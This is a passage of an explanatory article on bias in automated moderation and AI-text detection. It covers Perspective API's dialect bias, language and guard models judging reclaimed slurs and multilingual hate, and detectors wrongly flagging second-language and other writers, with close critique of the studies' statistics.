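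It worked only partly. On the larger set of tweets, the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the classifier wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the smaller set, the false positive rate for "offensive" rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but with only 49 tweets to improve on, the rise could easily be chance. Xia and colleagues found that they could not remove all traces of dialect without making the classifier much worse at finding abuse. Their figures cover only African American English, so they don't show how far the gap with other tweets narrowed.

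Automated debiasing works on the training data instead. Typical methods find examples that a crude model can classify from surface cues such as swear words, then drop them or give them less weight so that the final classifier learns from harder cases. Research that Harris and colleagues cite found that common techniques of this kind reduce bias against African American English less than correcting the training data does. Faulty labels would explain this result. Dropping easy examples can make the classifier rely less on surface cues, but if crowdworkers labeled a harmless tweet offensive and it stays in the data, the classifier still learns from the mistake, as it does with adversarial training.

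Correcting the labels is slow and expensive, and someone has to decide which labels are correct. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) report that methods of reducing bias borrowed from other language tasks have worked less well on toxicity than researchers expected, and suggest that this is because toxicity is so subjective. They also warn that if annotators are told about a writer's background, prejudiced ones might use it against the writer.

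### What dependence on Perspective cost researchers

Researchers kept using Perspective as these problems became known. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 61 used it to test language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 used it to filter language models' training text, and 18 were general critiques.

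One problem was that Perspective's scores changed without warning, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions researchers were using and did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon (2023) and her team rescored text that language models had written years earlier. GPT-3's toxicity on one standard measure fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although the text was unchanged. A researcher who compared a new model's score with GPT-3's published one would have credited the new model with an improvement that came from changes to Perspective. The team also rescored the 37 models in HELM, a public ranking of language models, and one OpenAI model moved from 34th place to 23rd.

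The scores were also easy to misread. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted them to a set of comments in which half were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7, a common threshold in research, meant a 70% chance of toxicity in such a set. In a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean only about a 17% chance. Amsterdam's welfare model had the same problem.

I think the most serious harm came from using Perspective at several stages of the same work. Some AI developers used it to remove text it rated as toxic before training a language model, and others used its scores as labels for training new classifiers. Researchers then used Perspective again to test the results. If it wrongly flags a harmless phrase in African American English, the filter removes the phrase from the training text, and the finished model rarely produces it. The test then gives the model a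 good score for avoiding the phrase. This process can't reveal the original mistake because every step relies on the same classifier. The same problem occurs when an agency tests a welfare model on its own past investigations.

Outsiders could measure Perspective's disparities, but they cannot tell whether the dialect gap came from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw, because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were or what they believed. Hartmann and colleagues want a replacement that researchers own and control, and they argue that the language models now used in Perspective's place do not yet meet their requirements.

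Much is known about Perspective's failures because Jigsaw published them, along with its data and measures. The long list of criticisms therefore does not show that Perspective was worse than closed tools that nobody can inspect. In real-world tests of hate speech detection, Perspective did poorly, but still better than academic models. After 31 December, nobody will be able to repeat earlier measurements of it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotators' guidelines before they are lost.

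## Language models as content moderators

Websites that relied on Perspective now need a replacement, and many are turning to large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Social media companies are also moving to language models, on a much larger scale. By June 2026 Meta had given them about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and it could cut human review by more than 90% for some kinds of content, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

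Meta and its staff disagree about how well language models moderate content. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, describes a Guardian report in which employees complain that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Meta replies that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because systems that make fewer mistakes on average can still make more for a small group of users.

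### Written rules instead of labelled examples

To change a rule in a classifier like Perspective, a company has to write new guidelines, pay people to label thousands of comments and retrain the classifier. A language model has already learned much about language from ordinary text, so a platform can put its rules in the prompt, the text the model receives with each post, and ask whether the post breaks them. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-as-Prompt* that the platform can then change a rule by editing the prompt.

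This could help the people Perspective misjudged. A website could write that a slur isn't hate speech when members of the targeted group use it about themselves, without first collecting thousands of harmless examples. But a badly worded prompt affects every decision, whereas individual mistakes in a large set of labelled comments partly cancel out. Palla and colleagues also cite evidence that small changes in format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter a model's answers. And to check whether the model applies a rule as intended, a platform still has to compare the model's decisions with human labels.

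Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models give priority to instructions from their developer over those from the businesses that use them. The developer's instructions may therefore override the rules a platform puts in its prompt.

Some companies use guard models, which are language models trained to decide whether text breaks a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks text against 14 types of hazard. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text and returns the probability that the text violates the policy. However, a model trained on past moderation decisions can repeat the judgements in them. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta moved from Google's Gemini to its own model, which it had trained on the decisions of human moderators.

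Older classifiers also remain in use, because large language models are often too slow and expensive to check every post. Kath, Badhe and colleagues write in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) that platforms typically reserve large language models for cases that smaller models handle badly, such as sarcasm. If a fast classifier labels a harmless post as abusive with high confidence and removes it, the post never reaches the larger model, which might have classified it correctly.

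### A test with reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Such slurs are hard for any moderator to judge because the same word can be friendly or hateful. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) and the b-word (for women). Members of the targeted communities had labelled the posts, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

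The study tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and one labelled WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as the baseline.

Simple accuracy is misleading here, since a system that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Chance and Chang therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

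κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose community members label 60% of posts as reclaimed and a model labels 50% as reclaimed. If the two sets of labels were independent, they would match on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of posts. If they match on 65%, kappa is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, negative for agreement below chance, and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, which is all that a system that always answers "reclaimed" achieves.

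The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, for which Llama 3 scored 0.04 and every other system scored zero or below. Perspective was near the bottom on other measures, so some of its possible replacements are an improvement. But systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose ones.

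WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly every derogatory one. A website that used it to moderate comments could see the same result. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, so this doesn't show that it fails at its intended job.

Llama Guard 3's errors are harder to excuse because its written policy is reasonable. The policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs don't meet this definition, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate.

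### Does explaining the rule help?

Chance and Chang then gave more guidance to the systems that accept instructions. They added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised the model's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study.

F1 combines precision (here, the share of posts the system calls reclaimed that really are) with recall (the share of reclaimed posts it recognises):

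F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because ShieldGemma could raise its scores simply by flagging less. A system that flagged nothing, and so treated every post as reclaimed, would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma did flag less with the extra statement, which lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts. The probability also fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts, making the system more likely to miss actual abuse. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the drop was slightly larger for derogatory posts. Any real improvement in distinguishing the two uses was probably confined to the f-word.

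The general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation were given full definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. With these definitions, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation, and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' written explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. The explanations repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in the models' reasons for calling a post *derogatory*. A moderator who reads such an explanation could easily take it as evidence that the model applied the definitions.

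### How far to trust the agreement figures

Three hundred posts is a small sample, especially when divided by slur. The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, date from 2024, and their developers have since released far more capable ones, which may read context better. Researchers would need to test current models before concluding that written rules can't solve this problem.

Chance and Chang also had to convert different kinds of output to a common label. They treated "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", although a post containing a reclaimed slur can break a rule for some other reason. They also counted a post as derogatory if human annotators had found no reclamation in it, which could include British posts that use the f-slur to mean a cigarette.

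The annotators and the models also answered slightly different questions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the relevant group. The prompt with definitions included this assumption, but the basic prompt did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the assumption rather than the definitions.

The labels themselves are the biggest reason for caution. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had only six to nine people label the posts for each slur. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two people. On whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

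The models' results followed the same order. If Black annotators agreed with one another no more than by chance, their majority vote is a very noisy standard, and even an excellent model might not match it. The low kappas for the n-word therefore can't show that the models understand Black users worst, as Chance and Chang suggest. The flagging rates of WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are better evidence of a problem, because they don't depend on borderline judgments about individual posts.

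Disagreement among annotators is understandable when they see only a line of text. In one case, two people chose opposite labels for a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

The author's identity matters too. Annotators said whether they would want each post reported if the author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. Perspective in effect scored posts containing the n-word as if the author was not Black. Its scores differed from the share of annotators who wanted a report by 0.42 on average if the author was Black, and by 0.14 if the author was not.

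Giving the software information about a post's author is an obvious remedy, and researchers are trying it. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to recognise reclaimed LGBT language in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. One version of the task supplies only the text, and another adds details such as the author's profile. But a platform that did this would have to guess its users' race or sexuality and then apply different rules to the same words. People who wanted to post abuse could also lie in their profiles.

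### Why false positives alone mislead

Most research on biased moderation counts harmless posts that a system wrongly flags. A group can also suffer when the system misses abuse aimed at its members. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors in eleven languages. They tested five openly available systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and another guard model, PolyGuard.

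The test sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, for which native speakers had written or checked the cases. Some were harmless but looked like hate, for example because they quoted abuse to condemn it. The others expressed hate without slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows the results for four of the languages.

| Language | Word list: harmless flagged / hate missed | Larger Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hate missed |
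|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 37% / 63% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences because it couldn't match any of the Hindi in the test. Its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, while the test sentences use Latin letters, as many people do online. The guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. An auditor who looked only at false positives would therefore wrongly conclude that all three systems treat Hindi speakers best.

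But one language can have high rates of both errors. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues compared the systems by AUC, the chance that a system scores a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one. They measured the systems against the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences the speakers recognised and the share of harmless ones they passed. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

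The larger Qwen3Guard model performed better on average than the small one, but it widened the gap between languages. Averaged over nine of the languages, AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Rankings of languages by error rate can mislead, because chance alone produces some gap between the best and the worst. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester tried 100 cases in each, the best and worst results would still differ by about 9 points on average. The larger Qwen3Guard's gap between languages in flagging harmless sentences was no bigger than chance would produce, but its gap in missed hate was 69 points, compared with the 24 expected from chance.

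All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin is its founder, Harding a co-founder and Kingston a senior adviser. The company could benefit from the paper's argument that moderation should be based on what a message does, not on its words. In the authors' example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an adult stranger but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise. The example is persuasive, but the authors don't test whether a system built on this principle works better. Their measurements of existing systems are easier to trust because the test sentences and code are public.

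Those measurements are also limited because the sentences are artificial and developers designed the guard models to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy. A language model given a carefully written hate speech policy might do better. But none of the eleven languages is among the worst-resourced, so speakers of smaller languages may face larger gaps.

Failing to catch abusive content can have grave consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that Meta is taking a similar risk. In May 2026 the company announced 8,000 job cuts, including jobs in platform safety.

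### Prejudice about the speaker

Language models can also be prejudiced against people because of their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 by adapting a sociolinguistics experiment in which listeners hear the same message in different accents and describe the speaker. They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and the models linked people who wrote in African American English with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty". The prejudice persisted in larger models and in models trained on human feedback.

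*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether dialect bias grows when a model compares two texts directly. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English version meant to express the same thing. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness, first separately and then in pairs.

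The team measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the standard version scores 0.3 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 0.6, a medium effect. When the models saw one tweet at a time, all three rated standard English as more articulate, with d about 0.6 to 0.7. Most gaps grew when the models saw the two versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's effects were on average 52% larger. Naming the dialects in the prompt generally widened the gaps further in side-by-side comparisons. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase, so it may not be general.

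The team tried to reduce the gap in Llama 3.1's scores between dialects by training it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others. In side-by-side comparisons, it narrowed four gaps and widened eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied between runs.

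Rating someone as inarticulate is different from finding them abusive, so the study doesn't show that a moderator based on these models would remove more posts by Black users. The more direct risk is in ranking, for instance when a platform uses a model to choose which of two reported comments a human should look at first.

### Whose judgement counts?

Datasets usually settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. If most labellers are outsiders, the result may reflect their prejudices or unfamiliarity with a dialect, as it did in the data behind earlier toxicity classifiers. Asking members of the targeted group is better, but they don't always agree either. If five of nine women find a post containing the b-word harmless and four want it removed, a majority vote would count any flag as a mistake. Chance and colleagues conclude that membership of a community is not enough to produce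 a reliable correct answer.

A platform could reply that its own policy decides what is correct. If the policy bans slurs no matter who uses them, WildGuard correctly flagged every reclaimed use, and any objection should be to the policy. If Llama Guard 3's own policy permits the posts it flagged, those flags were errors even by this standard.

Written policies leave room for interpretation, so models can apply the same policy differently. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) prompted models to identify harmful content while playing invented characters with strong political views. The characters hardly changed overall accuracy, but they changed which content the models labelled harmful. On political material, the models tended to understate the harm in attacks on their character's opponents, a slant that an overall accuracy figure would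 not reveal.

Neumann and colleagues add that people may start to write rules a model can apply rather than the rules they want. In self-governing online communities, volunteers work out what a rule means by arguing over difficult posts. If a model makes those decisions, the volunteers lose that practice, and the rules may fall behind changes in how members talk.

A platform's policy seems the right standard for checking whether its software does what users have been told it will do, but that check can't show whether the policy is fair to the people it affects. To find that out, the platform has to ask them, and it should record their disagreements instead of keeping only the majority's answer. Chance and Chang would leave cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers, and Neumann and colleagues want people to be able to appeal. Both proposals need staff. Meta employees told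 the Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected.

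## Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and publishers use another kind of content-judgement tool to decide whether a person wrote a text at all. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they regularly used AI detectors. Editors screen submissions with them too, and writers who deny using AI are left wondering what triggered the flag, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*

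Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show a teacher the copied passage, an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, so an honest student has no specific evidence to rebut. In a 2023 survey, also cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White and Latino teenagers. The accusations may have come from teachers' own suspicions as well as from software.

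### Predictable wording as a sign of a machine

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of a machine. They measured it by perplexity, which shows how much a text surprises a reference model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model assigned to the n words the writer used. Suppose a four-word phrase has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If the writer replaces one of the 1/4 words with a word of probability 1/100, the perplexity rises to about 6.3. The detector flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

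People writing in a second language tend to have a smaller vocabulary and use simpler grammar, so they often choose words that a language model rates as likely. As a result, low perplexity (high predictability) becomes a proxy for their language background.

Most newer detectors are classifiers trained on texts known to be written by humans or by machines. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two ways to train them. Developers can choose the inputs, such as style features and perplexity, or they can train an existing language model further on labelled essays so that it learns its own cues. The second method is usually slightly more accurate, but its decisions are hard to explain and it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

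Training on language learners' essays can, in principle, teach a detector that plain wording doesn't prove machine authorship. But *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors still respond largely to how typical a text is, so they could retain earlier detectors' bias against these writers.

### The 2023 study

The charge of bias was first made by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 as AI-written, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

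The team then asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays richer, more native-sounding wording, and to simplify the American essays so they read as if a non-native speaker had written them.

| Essays | Share flagged, original wording | Share flagged after ChatGPT's changes |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% (richer wording) |
| American eighth-graders | 5.2% | 56.7% (simpler wording) |

The first row is the stronger evidence. ChatGPT had revised the TOEFL essays, so a detector that recognised machine writing should have flagged more of them than before, but the seven detectors flagged far fewer. The second row is ambiguous, because the detectors may have responded to the simple wording or correctly detected ChatGPT's involvement.

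People who submit AI-written text as their own could evade the detectors by having ChatGPT reword it. The detectors flagged up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but no more than 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language".

### What the critics say

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, criticize the study for its small sample of 179 essays. They also say it didn't name the detectors it used, but it lists all seven. The sample size is a weak reason to doubt that a gap exists, because chance could move a share measured on 91 essays by about ten percentage points either way, and the gap was 56 points.

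A better objection is that the two groups differed in more than language. The TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational website, and people preparing for a test may learn set phrases. The American writers were about 13 years old and were answering different questions. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers keep looking for unfairness in writers' traits and neglect the conditions in which people write. The rewording experiment partly answers the first objection, because it compared each essay with a reworded version, but it can't show how much of the original gap came from language.

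The detectors have also changed. Liang and colleagues tested the versions available on 15 March 2023, most of which were built on GPT-2, a 2019 model. They warned that newer detectors might behave differently.

### The Educational Testing Service's evidence

The main contrary evidence comes from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Jiang and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 essays by real test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, written in response to 50 GRE questions, and reported that the detectors' accuracy was close to 100%. In *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) reported no evidence that the best detector was biased against non-native speakers.

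ETS's software shows that a detector can use perplexity as an input without producing a large bias. A plausible explanation is that its other inputs corrected for perplexity's effect. They include measures of things like grammatical errors, which language learners make more often than ChatGPT does.

Zu and colleagues, who also work at ETS, tested eight detectors on 1,000 human essays from an English proficiency test, presumably written mostly by second-language speakers. The four detectors based on an existing language model wrongly flagged 1 to 9 essays each, while the four with hand-picked inputs flagged 14 to 41 each. The highest rate, about 4%, is far below the 61% reported in 2023.

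ETS was testing its own detectors, though, in conditions few schools can match. It knows the questions in advance and has thousands of genuine answers to train on. A teacher who sets a new question and uses a general-purpose detector has neither advantage. Despite their low false positive rates, the detectors could also miss many AI-written essays. One trained only on GPT-3.5's essays missed 522 of 1,000 by GPT-4.

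### Tests by language, disability and dialect

Stowe and colleagues, at the security company Pindrop, tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils, about a quarter of them English learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag learners' essays, but the effect was usually small. Four detectors showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough for the team to consider meaningful.

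More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. Learners' average result was 0.18 higher than other pupils' with one detector that did no better than guessing, but only 0.001 higher with Desklib, the most accurate. The main analysis adjusts for perplexity, which would hide part of the bias if detectors flag learners because their writing has low perplexity.

The study also reports that seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag non-White learners, while only one was significantly more likely to flag White learners. This comparison is weak because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so the same difference would reach significance more easily in the larger group.

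*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) also covers disability and dialect. The table gives false positive rates, calculated from the share of human texts each detector correctly recognised.

| Detector | English learners / others | Disabled / other pupils | African American English / standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% / 15% | 19% / 16% | 80% / 65% |
| E5-small | 80% / 76% | 81% / 63% | 29% / 3% |
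| Radar | 37% / 35% | 35% / 34% | 48% / 28% |
| ZipPy | 83% / 77% | 74% / 85% | 2% / 1% |

All four detectors did worse on learners' essays. Three also did worse on disabled pupils' essays, while the fourth, ZipPy, did better. The dialect figures are weak evidence about schoolwork because the samples were short, informal texts, and detectors are unreliable on such texts regardless of who writes them. The authors work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector.

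Desklib had almost no gap for learners in one study and a gap of eight points in the other, although the two studies used some of the same essays. The choice of threshold may explain the difference. Basu and colleagues kept each detector's default threshold, while Stowe and colleagues used a sample of essays to choose a new one for each detector.

To study autistic writers, Chambers and Kelley compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. An OpenAI detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts as AI-written and 1.5% of the general ones. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. They could only guess which writers were autistic, and the detector is long out of date.

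The kind of text can matter much more than these differences between groups. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. A detector of the same 2019 type wrongly flagged 93% of the manuscripts, and the rate across all 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%.

Park and colleagues also tested a version of each manuscript that a native speaker had edited. After editing, the false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for another, which suggests that unpolished English isn't the whole problem. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between native and non-native writers. One author works at the editing company that supplied the data.

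### Commercial detectors

Most of these tests used free detectors, while many institutions pay for commercial ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a study by the University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas, compared three commercial detectors with an open one. According to BFI's summary of the study, the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors, while the open one wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer texts but performed poorly on very short ones, according to The Decoder.

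The research group Epoch AI tested the same three companies' detectors on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), The Decoder reports. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 495.

Vendors publish lower false positive rates for their own detectors. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a rate of 0.004% on academic essays for Pangram and quotes 0.51% for Turnitin, but each company chose its own essays. Turnitin has given a rate of 4% for individual sentences, and it declined to let Bloomberg test its service. Chambers and Kelley report Turnitin's claim that non-native writers faced significantly more false positives only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

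These low rates apply when only a verdict of "AI" counts as AI use. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found much higher false positive rates when "mixed" verdicts counted too. For GPTZero, also counting low-confidence verdicts made the false positive rate about ten times as high.

Second-language writers face a further risk if they use AI to translate or correct their own work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags are technically correct, since AI was used, but they can lead to accusations over help that the rules allow.

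### A thousand essays

When few students cheat, even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the essays it flags. Suppose chatbots wrote 20 of the 1,000 essays in one course, and the detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 18 chatbot essays and about 10 student essays, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. In a course where chatbots wrote 200 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 180 chatbot essays and 8 student essays, and about 4% of its flags would be wrong.

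If a detector had a false positive rate of 1% for native speakers and 1.5% for second-language writers, it would wrongly flag 10 of every 1,000 honest essays from the first group and 15 from the second, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But a university that receives 20,000 honest essays a year from second-language writers would wrongly flag 300 of them, compared with 200 at the native speakers' rate. If each student hands in 40 essays during a degree and the errors are independent, 33% of honest native speakers and 45% of honest second-language writers would be wrongly flagged at least once.

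The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged several times, and a disciplinary panel could easily mistake the repetition for proof.

### What institutions have decided

Several American universities have estimated how many papers a detector would wrongly flag. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects their statements. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after estimating that it could have wrongly labelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers students submitted in 2022. Washington State University, which cancelled its contract in February 2026, estimated almost 1,500 false flags among nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. Both estimates assume a 1% error rate and don't count actual mistakes.

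From 2023 to 2025, Washington State's hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in one in three AI cases because nothing except the detector's result pointed to cheating. Yale has switched off Turnitin's detector, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to provide one. Cornell considers detection unlikely to be a workable solution.

The universities' figures cover errors in general, not bias. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI held back a detector partly out of concern that it might disproportionately harm groups such as students learning English.

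Hao, who works at ETS, opposes banning detectors and compares them to cars, which societies regulate despite accidents. He wants institutions to agree on common rules, compare take-home essays with supervised ones, and check a flag against other evidence, such as a record of the student's keystrokes. These steps would protect students better than a score alone, but keystroke records exist only if the school collected them as the student wrote.

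### Does the 2023 finding still hold?

The 61% figure still circulates. In August 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a guest article by the founder of an education-technology company, used the study to warn British universities about detectors. The figure is almost certainly far too high for the leading commercial products. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of all honest essays, and second-language writers produce a fifth of those essays, then at most 2.5% of their honest essays are wrongly flagged, even if every false flag falls on them.

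Many open detectors still flag English learners more often than other writers, but the gap is usually small, and smaller than first reported. The ETS results show that careful training can bring the error rate for second-language writers very low. It is still unclear whether the commercial detectors that schools buy are biased in the same way. Independent tests of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai found few false flags, but they compared genres and lengths of text, so they can't show whether those flags fall mostly on people writing in a second language.
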